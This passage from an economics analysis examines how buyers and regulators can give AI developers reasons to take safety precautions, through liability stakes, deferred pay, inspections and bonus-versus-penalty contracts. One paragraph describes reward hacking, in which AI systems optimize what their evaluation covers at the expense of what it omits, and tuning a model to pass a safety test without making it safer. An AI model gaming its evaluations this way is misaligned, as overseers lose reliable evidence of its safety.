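- Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for the risk through its premiums. It improves care if the insurer can observe precautions, but it can make care worse if the insurer cannot, since the developer no longer has its own assets at risk.
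- A minimum level of assets keeps out firms with too little to lose. It also excludes firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. A 50-billion-dollar minimum would leave frontier AI to a few very rich companies.
- Liability for a parent company or another party with control over the developer adds that party's assets to the stake. It works only if the party can really influence the developer's decisions.
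- Direct safety rules require the precautions themselves, but the regulator must know which ones to require.
- Criminal penalties threaten managers with prison, which they can suffer however little money they have. They are costly for society to impose.

Safety rules seem the most promising of these for the example, because a firm that could never pay a 50-billion-dollar penalty can afford 100 million dollars a year. Shavell suspects that a combination would be best.

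### Promised pay that grows while nothing goes wrong

The 2010 model by Biais and colleagues concerns the best long-term contract for an agent who starts with no money. The project earns a steady profit but occasionally causes large losses, which the principal bears. Both sides can make binding promises for the indefinite future, and the agent is less patient than the principal.

The contract keeps an account of the pay that the agent can expect in future. It works like this:

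1. While there is no loss, the promised pay grows, but the agent receives nothing.
2. Once the promise reaches a certain level, the agent starts to receive a regular income, and the promise stops growing relative to the project's size.
3. After a loss, the principal cuts the promise by B/Δλ for each unit of the project's size. The income stops until the promise has grown back.
4. If too little is left for another cut of this kind, the principal shrinks the project.

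The cut must be at least B/Δλ, or the agent would not take care. Biais and colleagues find that it should be exactly that size, since a larger cut would make the principal more likely to have to shrink a profitable project later.

Shrinking works because a smaller project gives the agent less to gain from carelessness. Suppose a catastrophe occurs when a developer is running the example's system at full size and has been promised 80 billion dollars in pay. The buyer cuts the promise by 50 billion, leaving 30 billion. The full project requires a stake of 50 billion, so the buyer reduces it to 60% of its size. Carelessness then saves the developer only 60 million dollars a year, and a stake of 30 billion is again enough to deter it.

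For an AI system, size could mean the number of users, the tasks it may perform or how long it may act without supervision. The buyer would limit deployment in proportion to what the developer has to lose and relax the limits as that amount grows. A developer with only a $200 million contract at risk could start at 0.4% of full size. In the model, the principal likewise lets the project grow once promised pay reaches a certain level, and starts paying the agent only at a higher level.

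Biais and colleagues compare this to bank regulation, which limits a bank's activities according to its capital. They argue that capital rules are not enough and that regulators should also tie managers' pay to long-term records. In slides from 2008, they describe a version with insurance. The firm pays the first B/Δλ of each loss from its cash reserves, the insurer pays the rest, and the firm must shrink if its reserves fall too low. In the AI example, the developer would pay the first 50 billion dollars and the insurer 150 billion. The insurer's expected annual cost would be 150 million dollars.

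Deployment limits fit this model only if the cost of precautions falls with the size of the deployment. That is roughly true of monitoring users' requests and of delays that reduce sales. But testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release costs about the same whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million. Suppose that halving the deployment halves the effect of precautions on the risk, to 0.001, while their cost stays at 100 million dollars. The necessary stake then doubles to 100 billion dollars. The limit still reduces the expected harm directly, but it makes the developer less willing to take precautions. Biais and colleagues expect their results to hold under small departures from strict proportionality, but a large fixed cost is a bigger departure than that.

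The rarity of catastrophes also makes a larger reserve harder to justify. At a discount rate of 5%, a promise that starts at the minimum of 50 billion dollars needs about 14 years without a loss to reach 100 billion, the level at which one catastrophe no longer forces the buyer to shrink the project. Such a reserve is useful only if a catastrophe occurs, and in the example a careful developer has one every thousand years on average. Under the paper's condition, if the buyer's discount rate is 4%, the reserve is worth holding only if the example's system earns an operating profit of more than 21 billion dollars a year. Otherwise, the buyer shrinks the project after every catastrophe.

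The model assumes that the developer survives a loss, goes through a period without pay, and then has a chance to recover. If the first catastrophe bankrupts the developer or leads the government to close it, these later stages never happen. Only the original condition remains, that the developer must have 50 billion dollars to lose from the first day, so the buyer cannot let this sum build up while the system runs at full size. If the catastrophe leaves nobody to enforce the contract or pay what it promises, the developer loses its deferred pay whatever the terms say, so the contract adds nothing to its existing reasons for care.

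The assumption that promises are binding is also strong. After a catastrophe, the buyer would have to shrink a service that its staff may depend on, even though doing so could no longer prevent the harm. The threat will not deter a developer that expects the buyer to relent. GSA's agreement with OpenAI lasts 27 months, too short to cover 14 years of growing rewards.

### A developer's market value as the stake

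The leading AI developers may already have enough to lose. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at 83 dollars a share, which valued the company at 1.5 trillion dollars (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over 97 dollars (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI was in early talks in September to raise funding at a valuation of around 1.4 trillion dollars (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*).

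If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth 1.5 trillion dollars, its owners should be willing to spend up to 3 billion dollars a year on precautions as effective as those in the example, which is 30 times what those precautions cost. The precautions would be worth their cost even if the catastrophe reduced the company's value by only 3.3%, or 50 billion dollars. On these figures, Anthropic's shareholders have a good reason to want the example's precautions even without a special contract.

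This is a real incentive, and discussions of judgment-proof developers should take it into account, but it depends on the catastrophe reducing the company's value. If nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or a court blames only the user, the shares may soon recover. Customers who cannot easily switch may stay. An agency that depends on one developer weakens both that developer's incentive and its own bargaining position.

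Market value is also much less useful for compensating victims than for deterring carelessness. Most of it comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and those expectations would collapse just as victims filed their claims. If the catastrophe cut Anthropic's value by 90%, the remaining 150 billion dollars would not cover 200 billion of harm. Because of limited liability, shareholders would lose no more than they had invested, and in bankruptcy the victims would compete with other creditors for what was left.

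A cash bond is easier to seize than a share price. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so it could in principle post a 50-billion-dollar bond. But the bond would tie up more than 60% of that money. If it earned one percentage point less than Anthropic could earn elsewhere, it would cost 500 million dollars a year, more than the harm the precautions prevent. No single customer could demand such a bond, and even a regulator should want a cheaper arrangement.

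A company's owners may also care less about its losses than its total value suggests. An investment fund that holds shares in several AI developers loses less if customers move from one of them to another. But if the fund also owns banks and power companies that a catastrophe would damage, it should want more caution than an investor who owns only the developer. However, the fund cannot see the developer's precautions, and its holding may be too small to make inquiries worthwhile.

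Executives, rather than shareholders, decide when to release a model. Suppose an executive holds 1 billion dollars of shares that a catastrophe would make worthless, and skipping the precautions costs this person 2 million dollars a year in expectation. If an early release would bring a bonus of 3 million dollars, the executive gains by skipping them, even though the company's owners lose. This supports Biais and colleagues' view that regulators should look at managers' pay as well as the firm's capital.

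A high market value increases what a company's owners can lose by being cautious, as well as what they can lose in a catastrophe. Investors value a company at 1.5 trillion dollars because they expect it to grow quickly and stay ahead of its rivals. In the example, carelessness reduces the company's expected value by 0.2% a year, so its owners gain from skipping precautions whenever doing so adds more than that. A release that puts the company a few months ahead of OpenAI could easily be worth more than 0.2%, given that Anthropic's shares rose by 17% in a day. Market value therefore protects much better against neglecting cheap tests than against releasing a model too soon.

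The stake also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic was worth 965 billion dollars in May, so its value rose by more than half in six months and could fall as fast. A developer whose investors are losing confidence has less to lose and may need a successful release more urgently.

Even these companies are worth too little to have a large enough stake in preventing the worst catastrophes. If the harm were 10 trillion dollars, lowering its annual chance by 0.002 would be worth 20 billion a year, but a company worth 1.5 trillion would spend at most 3 billion on it. A developer worth 5 billion would spend no more than 10 million a year, a tenth of what the example's precautions cost. If it can build a system as dangerous as those of the leading companies, someone else would have to provide the other 45 billion of the 50 billion stake needed to justify the precautions.

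## Waiting for evidence and inspecting precautions

In the running example, the developer needs 50 billion dollars at stake because a single year's outcome is such weak evidence of care. With better evidence, a smaller stake would be enough. The buyer can get better evidence by holding back payment for longer or by sending someone to check the precautions.

### Paying later

Waiting helps only if the developer's hidden choice continues to affect the risk. If this year's monitoring prevents only this year's catastrophes, the buyer learns nothing about it from a clean record five years from now, unless failures take years to come to light. Suppose instead that the developer spends the 100 million dollars once, on the system's design, and that this lowers the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.1% a year for as long as the system runs. These figures are also illustrative.

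*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) models a choice of this kind. An agent takes one hidden action, and evidence about it arrives over time. The principal can promise payments that depend on the full record of evidence, but it cannot make the agent pay. The agent is also more impatient than the principal, so a delayed payment costs the principal more than it is worth to the agent.

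For a record without failures, their measure of information is

I(t) = 1 − (chance of a clean record up to t without precautions ÷ chance with them)

The information I(t) is the likelihood ratio rearranged to run from zero, when the record provides no evidence, to one, when it is conclusive. In the example, I(t) equals 1 − e^(−Δλt), or about 0.2% after one year and 2% after ten. The promised bonus must be worth at least 100 million dollars divided by I(t) to the developer today, so doubling the information halves the minimum bonus. The table assumes that the developer's discount rate is five percentage points above the buyer's.

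| Years before payment | Information, I(t) | Value of the bonus to the developer today | Cost to the buyer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | $50 billion | $53 billion |
| 5 | 1.0% | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| 10 | 2.0% | $5.1 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 20 | 3.9% | $2.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 40 | 7.7% | $1.3 billion | $9.6 billion |

The buyer should keep waiting while information grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of delay. For rare failures, the best wait is roughly one year divided by the gap in discount rates, which is 20 years here and would be about 91 years with a gap of one percentage point. The rarity of the failure greatly affects the size of the bonus but barely changes the best date.

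Waiting 20 years cuts the buyer's cost by 87%, but the buyer still pays $6.9 billion to get the developer to spend $100 million on precautions. If the system ran for those 20 years and the buyer discounted at 4%, the harm avoided would be worth about $5.5 billion today, so even a regulator that counted all of it would be better off not offering the bonus.

AI systems rarely run for close to 20 years. If the developer retires this one after two, the information stops growing once it reaches 0.4%, and the bonus cannot fall below 25 billion dollars however long the buyer delays payment. Harm that surfaces late, such as the theft of a model's parameters, is an exception and gives the buyer a better reason to defer payment.

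Hoffmann and colleagues prove that when neither side minds risk, the best contract pays on at most two dates. The buyer loses nothing by paying only if the record is the most favourable possible, which here means no failure. If the developer has no attractive alternative to the contract, the buyer pays on a single date, chosen to give the most information for the cost of waiting.

A developer with other customers will insist on a package of a certain value, and that value determines how much information the buyer needs. If the package must be worth $5.1 billion anyway, a ten-year delay is enough. When evidence arrives in bursts, say after two major audits, an early payment combined with a late one can be cheaper than a single payment in between. A third date doesn't help, because the buyer can reach any required average with two. By the same rule, if the contract is worth only $200 million,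 the precautions would cost half its value, so the information would have to reach 50%, which takes 347 years.

A risk-averse developer would want its pay spread over more dates and outcomes. In that case, the buyer should demand a better record for the same payment as time passes. The model also implies that closer monitoring reduces the need to defer pay for a long time.

### When compulsory deferral backfires

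After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made bankers wait for their bonuses. In 2021, Britain's rules required a delay of three to seven years for bankers who took major risks, and let banks claw back the money for seven to ten years. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) examines what happens when a bank's shareholders can change the rest of the pay package in response.

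In their model, a manager secretly chooses how much care to put into risk management, which affects the bank's failure rate from then on. The shareholders want too little care because they expect the government to bail out the bank's lenders, which makes risky borrowing cheap. A deferral rule does not change that motive. It only makes some pay packages more expensive, much as a tax would. It therefore increases care only if it raises the cost of inducing carelessness by more than the cost of inducing care.

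A moderate compulsory delay increases care if the manager has good job offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the value of the package, so the shareholders can induce more care only by paying later. Packages that induce a lot of care therefore already satisfy the rule, which raises the cost only of packages that induce less. But inducing more care also takes a larger bonus, which costs more to delay. Once the compulsory delay is long enough, this added cost always outweighs the first effect, and as the delay grows without limit, the shareholders stop paying for care at all. If the manager has no good alternatives and the failure rate is constant over time, as in the running example, a slightly longer delay changes nothing and a much longer one reduces care.

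Clawing back bonuses adds nothing in this model, because shareholders who must delay a bonus already make it conditional on the bank's survival until the payment date. They can also replace part of the bonus with salary. To prevent that substitution, a clawback must also cover salaries, and even then it helps only if the manager has good outside offers.

Like the bank's shareholders, an AI developer's shareholders would escape much of the cost of a catastrophe. Senior AI staff tend to have excellent outside offers, which favours a moderate deferral rule, but seven clean years give only 1.4% on the information scale in the example. Hoffmann and colleagues think bank regulators should regulate pay only if they cannot make shareholders put up more capital, and the same order seems right for AI developers. These are not reasons against a buyer choosing to defer its own payments, because that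 buyer wants the care it is paying for.

### Testing the record as it grows

Many AI customers can leave at any time, which complicates any payment based on a long record. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that can secretly send a customer's requests to a cheaper, worse model. Two natural contracts fail. If the customer pays only for a perfect record but leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model. If the customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, and may profit more from using the cheaper one.

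The paper illustrates the second failure with two older Claude models on a set of 50 programming tasks. Opus 4.1 solved 61% and Sonnet 3.7 solved 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. Reaching a first success therefore costs much less with Sonnet, even though it fails more often.

In their solution, the customer keeps a running ratio that starts at one. After each task, the customer multiplies it by the probability that the cheap model would produce that result, divided by the probability that the good model would. With these two models, a success multiplies the ratio by 0.82 and a failure multiplies it by 1.28. Whenever the customer leaves, it pays the provider a fixed sum if the ratio is at most one, and nothing otherwise. After ten tasks, the provider is paid if six succeeded, which gives a ratio of 0.82, but not if only five did, which gives 1.28.

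Velasevic and colleagues prove that no other contract gives the provider a reason to use the good model, whatever the customer's rule for leaving, with a smaller maximum payment. For a given rule, the payment must be at least

saving from using the cheap model ÷ distance between the two sets of probabilities

where the distance is the largest difference between the chances that the two models give to any group of possible records. The customer needs enough for the worst rule.

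If the customer doesn't know how the cheap model would perform, it can use a version of the contract based on betting. The provider promises an average score, and an auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets before each result that the score will fall short. The customer withholds payment only if the auditor has more than a set limit when the contract ends. If the limit is 20 dollars, a provider that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of losing its payment, no matter when the customer leaves.

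This design is well suited to detecting a substituted model, since an agency may see thousands of results a day, but it is much less useful for catastrophes. For a one-year contract in the running example, the saving is 100 million dollars and the distance is 0.002, so the formula again gives 50 billion dollars. Each clean year multiplies the ratio by 0.998, so a careless developer with no catastrophe passes the test every year, as a careful one does. A single catastrophe triples the ratio, which then takes about 550 clean years to fall back below one. An agency could instead apply the method to a frequent warning sign, such as the share of sampled dangerous requests that a model answers, provided that the sign rises and falls with the risk of catastrophe.

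### Copying a skilled record

Besides neglecting precautions, the developer might take hidden risks that make its performance look better. *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young 2012) describes this problem among investment managers, drawing on Young's earlier work with the statistician Dean Foster.

They imagine a trader, McCoy, who manages 500 million dollars and earns 20% of any gain above the stock market's return. McCoy has no skill. He buys the whole market and then sells options that entitle their buyers to the entire fund if share prices fall below a certain level. This has about a 5% chance of happening each year, so buyers pay about 5% of the fund's value for the options. In the other 95% of years, he appears to have beaten the market by five percentage points and collects a 5 million dollar bonus.

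An employer cannot easily tell a skilled trader from one who is taking a hidden risk of ruin. Noe and Young consider an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or to be running a hidden 7.4% annual risk of ruin. They calculate that if the manager beats the market by 8% every year, the investor would need about 38 years of results to be 95% sure that the manager is skilled.

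Suppose the employer defers McCoy's bonus for five years and pays it only if the fund survives, which has a 77% chance of happening. By then his apparent gains will have compounded to 28%, so the deferred bonus will be 27.6 million dollars, compared with a total of 25 million for five annual bonuses of 5 million. After allowing for the chance of ruin, deferral hardly changes his expected pay, which is 21.4 million with deferral and 21.5 million without it.

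A clawback lasting another five years would reduce his expected gain to about $16.5 million if he kept selling the options. But he can stop selling them once the bonus arrives and simply hold the market, which leaves no option losses to trigger the clawback. To remove the gain, the employer would have to fine him about $95 million if the fund collapsed, and he presumably does not have that much. Noe and Young report a general result by Foster and Young that under limited liability, any pay scheme that rewards skilled risk-takers also significantly rewards lucky imitators.

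Seeing McCoy's positions would solve the problem in this simple case. An employer who knew about the options would see that their expected cost cancels out the money McCoy received for them, and would pay no bonus. But Noe and Young point out that in practice many ordinary-looking trades have the same structure, and a trader may sincerely believe he is talented.

Much of this applies to AI. A developer that cuts testing can release sooner and charge less, and its customers see the benefits long before any disaster. In the original example, precautions cost 100 million dollars a year, so a careless developer saves 500 million over five years. Its chance of a clean record over that period is 98.5%, compared with 99.5% for a careful developer. Deferring payment for five years therefore makes the careless developer only one percentage point less likely to be paid, whereas McCoy faced a 23% chance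 of losing his bonus.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. McCoy can choose his risk of ruin and knows roughly what it is, because the options have a market price. An AI developer may not know its own risk, and taking more of it does not reliably produce a better model. McCoy loses little more than his job, whereas Anthropic's owners could lose a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Inspection also helps less with AI, because a missing security control has no market price that an inspector could look up, as an employer can for an option.

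Noe and Young then compare a scientist with a bank's risk manager. Each can make an effort that costs them £10,000 and is worth £10 million to their employer. The scientist's effort creates a 1% chance of an invention worth £1 billion. A £1 million bonus for the invention is enough to motivate the scientist, and it costs the employer only £10,000 on average because it is seldom paid. The risk manager's effort removes a 1% chance that a £1 billion bank will collapse. Motivating the manager also takes a £1 million bonus, for avoiding a collapse, but a diligent manager collects it every time. If the manager has a typical dislike of risk, the bonus needed falls to about £330,000, which is still 33 times the cost of the effort.

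A bank's survival does not prove effort the way an invention does. A buyer should therefore look for evidence that careless developers cannot easily produce, such as the discovery of a serious flaw before release. The buyer should be careful about paying the developer itself for finding flaws, since it could leave some in place to find later. Noe and Young note that armies punish sentries caught asleep rather than relying on rewards for nights without an attack. This works because another person can check whether a sentry is awake.

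### Checking the precautions

Suppose an inspector has a 20% chance each year of discovering that the developer has skipped its precautions. Skipping them saves 100 million dollars, so a penalty of 500 million (100 million divided by 0.2) is enough to deter it. If the buyer could act only after a catastrophe, the penalty would have to be 50 billion dollars, a hundred times as much, because the chance of catching the developer would be a hundred times lower.

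Inspections also provide evidence sooner. A careless developer has an 80% chance of passing each inspection, while a careful one always passes. A buyer who starts out undecided would be 90% confident that the developer is careful after 10 passes and 95% confident after 14. Reaching 95% confidence by waiting to see whether catastrophes occur would take about 1,470 years.

These figures depend on several assumptions. A careful developer must never fail an inspection. If it sometimes does, the necessary stake becomes

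B ÷ (chance that a careless developer fails − chance that a careful one fails)

| Evidence that triggers the penalty | Chance if careless | Chance if careful | Smallest sufficient stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.1% | $50 billion |
| Weak inspection | 5% | 0% | $2 billion |
| Inspection with false alarms | 20% | 5% | $667 million |
| Inspection in the main example | 20% | 0% | $500 million |
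| Three independent inspections | 49% | 0% | $205 million |

With false alarms, a careful developer would expect to pay $33 million a year in undeserved penalties, which it would add to its price. An appeal process could lower that cost if it did not also let careless developers avoid penalties.

The developer must also be able to pay the penalty, which is far more realistic at $500 million than at $50 billion. Even $500 million exceeds the value of most AI contracts. If the developer could lose only a $200 million contract, the inspector would need a 50% chance of catching a violation. The buyer must also enforce the penalty after an ordinary inspection, when no one has been hurt and its own staff may be pushing to keep the service.

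The calculation also assumes that the developer takes either all the precautions or none. Suppose it could skip half of them, saving 50 million dollars, with only a 5% chance of being caught. Deterring that would require a loss of a billion dollars if it is caught. The 20% chance of detection must also hold when the developer tries to lower it, for instance by preparing records when it knows that an inspector is coming. Most important, the inspected precautions must reduce the risk, and which AI precautions an inspector can check is an empirical question. If all this holds, society should be willing to spend up to 300 million dollars a year on inspection, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of the precautions.

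*Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) compares inspecting goods on delivery with paying later if customers have found no adulteration. In its model, deferred payment can completely deter cheating, which inspection alone cannot do, and using both is no better than using the right one. The choice depends partly on how fast customers discover defects relative to how much more the supplier pays to borrow than the buyer does. Customers may notice a bad ingredient within months. But if the evidence is a catastrophe that precautions make less likely by 0.2 percentage points a year, delaying payment costs far more than the resulting information is worth.

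Babich and Tang also find deferral preferable when the threat from adulteration is low, but here the threat is high. *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk* adds that deferral generally leads the buyer to order less than is ideal, whereas inspection does not. Both models concern goods that an inspector can test, and an AI developer's security practices are harder to sample than a product like milk powder.

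Inspectors need a reason to be careful too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies people who correct an AI system's work and are paid according to the accuracy of the result. As the system's error rate p falls, the pay needed to sustain their effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, because they have fewer errors to find. The same problem would arise with inspectors rewarded for finding missing precautions once most developers complied. The buyer could plant known faults for inspectors to find, or send a second team to repeat a few inspections.

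### Effort that inspectors cannot see

Inspection can also make unmeasured precautions worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers.)

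Suppose one task is measurable and the other is not, and the agent does not mind risk. The best reward for a unit of measured effort is then

value of that effort − (value of unmeasured effort × amount of it displaced)

If each extra hour of measured work displaces 0.6 hours of equally valuable unmeasured work, the employer should pay only 40% of what the measured work is worth. If doing one kind of work makes the other easier, the employer should pay more than the full value. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is best in the extreme case where the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the two tasks compete directly for attention, even if the employer can measure the measured task well. This result assumes that the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which they think is true of many people.

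Suppose that precautions in the running example reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Capability tests, which an inspector can check, account for 0.12 points, and careful security work, which outsiders cannot judge, accounts for the other 0.08. A developer has been doing the security work voluntarily but not the tests. If a penalty for missing tests makes it move its specialists from security work to testing, the risk falls by only 0.04 points. The inspection then avoids 80 million dollars of expected harm a year, instead of the 240 million it would avoid if the security work continued. The buyer sees a full set of test reports and may well believe that it has obtained the larger benefit.

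*Regulating deferred incentive pay* finds a related problem with waiting. The agent in its model has two tasks: winning new business, which is visible immediately, and checking that business carefully, which has effects that are visible only later. Requiring pay to be deferred can raise or lower the amount of checking, depending on how important the new business is. An AI developer's release schedule and safety work differ in much the same way.

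With AI, the system under test can also adapt to the measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to AI systems, which optimize what their evaluation covers at the expense of what it leaves out. A developer under pressure to pass a safety test might train its model until it passed, without making the model safer in situations the test omits.

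One reply is to inspect at random. Suppose there are five precautions costing 20 million dollars each, and an inspector has time to check only one a year. If the developer knows which one will be checked, it can take only that precaution and save 80 million dollars. If the inspector chooses at random and always spots a missing precaution, each has a 20% chance of being checked, and with a penalty of 100 million dollars for the one found missing, the developer gains nothing on average by skipping any of them. Random inspection lets a small budget cover many precautions, but it doesn't help with those an inspector could not judge even on site.

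The buyer can also use several measures that are hard to satisfy all at once, such as test reports, access logs, private interviews with staff and attempted break-ins by outside experts. If three independent checks each have a 20% chance of exposing carelessness, there is a 49% chance that at least one will expose it. The checks are much less useful if all three rely on documents that the developer wrote. The best measure to add is one whose results get worse when the developer neglects work that the other measures miss.

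When nobody can measure a precaution, the buyer can weaken the rewards that compete with it, such as the early-delivery bonus. Firms have paid safety bonuses shortly before industrial disasters, so those bonuses may need weakening too. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest restricting the agent's other activities, and dividing jobs so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest. An AI buyer could hire an outside laboratory to run the capability tests and require the developer to keep a separate security team, with a fixed budget and salaries that do not depend on release dates. The inspector would then only have to check that the team existed, had the money and was not working on something else.

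## Experiments comparing bonuses with penalties

Suppose a buyer offers a developer $20 million plus a $10 million bonus for passing an inspection. It could instead offer $30 million minus a $10 million penalty for failing. Under both contracts, the developer receives $30 million if it passes and $20 million if it fails, whereas in the earlier comparison, a $50 billion bonus cost the buyer far more than a $50 billion penalty. Many people are loss-averse, meaning that losing a sum hurts them more than gaining it pleases them. If managers feel this way, the penalty wording could make them more careful at no extra cost to the buyer.

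Experimenters compare bonuses with penalties by offering two groups contracts that differ only in wording. In an early experiment, described in an IZA World of Labor review, 68 MBA students played employees of an imaginary firm and chose how hard to work. More effort cost the student money but made the firm more likely to reach its target, much as precautions only change the odds of a catastrophe. One group had a $20 salary plus a $10 bonus if the firm reached the target, and the other had a $30 salary minus a $10 penalty if it missed. The bonus group chose 57% of the maximum effort on average, and the penalty group chose 74%.

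Results from a Chinese electronics factory were much weaker. Some workers could earn 80 yuan for each week they met a target. Others were told they had a provisional bonus of 320 yuan for the four weeks, which would shrink by 80 yuan for each week they missed the target. The penalty wording raised productivity by about 1% but had no effect on product inspectors.

In Jonathan de Quidt's *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2014), online workers were 25% more likely to accept a transcription job when its pay was described as including a penalty for failure rather than a bonus for success. This suggests that workers' refusal is not the reason firms rarely use penalty contracts. The penalty contract also raised performance by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker to about the 58th percentile.

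Three years later, *Bonus versus penalty* (de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues, 2017) found no statistically significant difference in output between workers offered a bonus and workers facing an equivalent penalty. In the experiment, 853 online workers turned words into number codes for ten minutes. They were paid either $0.50 plus $1.50 for reaching a target, or $2.00 minus $1.50 for missing it. When the workers did not know the target, they encoded an average of 41 words under the penalty and 40 under the bonus. When they knew it was 45 words, they averaged 38 under the penalty and 39 under the bonus. The part with the hidden target had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, the average in similar earlier studies. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than those studies suggested.

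### What the experiments show together

In *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, Ferraro and Tracy (2022) combined the results of 26 experiments and then ran their own. The table shows how penalty wording affected productivity.

| Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
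| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Between laboratory and field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Laboratory, corrected for publication bias | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| All 26, corrected for publication bias | 0.00 | −0.14 to 0.14 |

The correction is needed because the smaller experiments, most of them in laboratories, reported larger effects. That pattern would arise if researchers and journals tended not to publish small studies that found little or no effect. Ferraro and Tracy used a standard method that estimates the missing results and adds them back. The method cannot prove that those studies exist, and the smaller experiments might have found larger effects because penalty wording works better in laboratories.

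They therefore ran a larger laboratory experiment, in which 268 students counted the ones in grids of 25 digits. Each student worked for four minutes under each contract. The bonus contract paid 25 cents per correct grid. Under the penalty contract, students received $25 in cash and returned 25 cents for every grid short of 100. They completed 30.2 grids on average under the penalty and 29.3 under the bonus, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. That difference is about a third of the average effect in earlier laboratory experiments, which supports the view that publication bias had inflated the earlier average.

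When the students could choose a contract for another round, 66% preferred the bonus and 22% the penalty. Nearly all of the gain in productivity came from those who preferred the penalty. They had been slower than the others under the bonus, and the penalty only raised them to the others' level. The overall preference for the bonus seems to contradict de Quidt's recruitment result, but his workers decided whether to accept a single offer, and many may have been curious about an unfamiliar kind of contract. Ferraro and Tracy's students had tried both contracts, so their choices are probably better evidence of what people want.

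In the running example, even a strong dislike of losses would leave the required stake far larger than the contract. If a developer's managers felt a dollar lost in a penalty twice as keenly as a dollar spent on precautions, the smallest sufficient stake would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion, which is still 125 times the value of a $200 million contract. They might also see the $100 million spent on precautions as a loss, in which case the stake would hardly fall.

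### When the worker is a firm

Almost all of these experiments studied individuals or small teams. But *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) compared bonuses with penalties at 294 American car dealerships, with $66 million in bonuses at stake. Dealers earned a large bonus in any month their sales reached 110% of a target based on past years. For four months, the manufacturer paid about half of them this bonus at the start of the month and took back whatever they failed to earn. The rest received their bonuses afterwards, as usual.

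The prepaid dealers sold about 3.8% fewer cars. The evidence that prepayment reduced sales is fairly weak, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if prepayment had no effect. But the trial also found no evidence that prepayment increased them, and its margin of error includes a gain of at most about half a percent.

Each dealer usually had two targets for different groups of models, with a larger bonus for one group. Prepaid dealers became less likely to finish just short of the target with the larger bonus. Some sold enough extra cars to pass it, while others sold fewer of those models and seem to have turned to the other group. Pierce and colleagues explain that the threat of a loss encourages people to do whatever avoids it, whether or not that helps the firm that set the contract.

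In one example, a seller of a single product can make ten sales for certain or take a gamble that is equally likely to produce any number from 7 to 14. The gamble averages 10.5 sales, so a seller paid for each sale should take it. But if the seller has a target of ten and feels each sale below it three times as strongly as each sale above it, the seller will choose the certain ten, and average sales will fall. Penalty wording reliably helps only if the actions that reduce the chance of a loss also raise expected output.

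An AI buyer may want this kind of caution, but a developer can also protect its money by making failures harder to discover. In another experiment covered by IZA World of Labor, 259 students searched tables for pairs of numbers that added up to ten. Some earned €1.50 per table solved, while others received €30 at the start and had to return the part they didn't earn. When the experimenters checked the answers, the two groups performed about equally well. When students reported their own scores and shredded their answer sheets, those who had received the money first claimed to have solved 76% more tables than the others. A buyer that wants to claw back money after an AI incident should therefore not rely on the developer to report it.

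The dealership trial is a limited guide to how frontier developers would behave. Only 24% of the dealers in the bonus programme took part. Nearly all the manufacturer's dealerships are privately owned, and many have small management teams. Pierce and colleagues suggest that such firms may behave more like individuals than large companies do.

### Losses that people seldom experience

In Ferraro and Tracy's experiment, no student completed more than 50 of the 100 grids, so everyone had to return at least half of the advance. By contrast, a careful developer in the running example would pay its penalty about once in a thousand years. Psychologists have studied how people respond to rare losses, mostly with what *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls a "computerized money machine". A person sees two buttons on a screen and learns what each pays by clicking it. Experimenters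 compare the choices of people who learn this way with those of people who read the payoffs and their probabilities beforehand.

People tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they make a single choice from a written description. But when they choose repeatedly and get feedback, they give small probabilities too little weight and act as if "it won't happen to me", according to *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making*. A likely reason is that people rely on a few remembered outcomes, which usually include no rare event. In the running example, a developer that skips precautions for ten years has a 97% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If none occurs, its managers will remember that carelessness saved a billion dollars over the decade and did no apparent harm.

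*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment that separated the effect of an outcome's rarity from that of its extremity. People gave rare outcomes more weight when they were also extreme, but rarity had the larger effect, so they still gave extreme rare outcomes too little weight. The participants had at least seen the outcomes they were learning about, whereas an AI developer may never have seen the catastrophe its contract describes.

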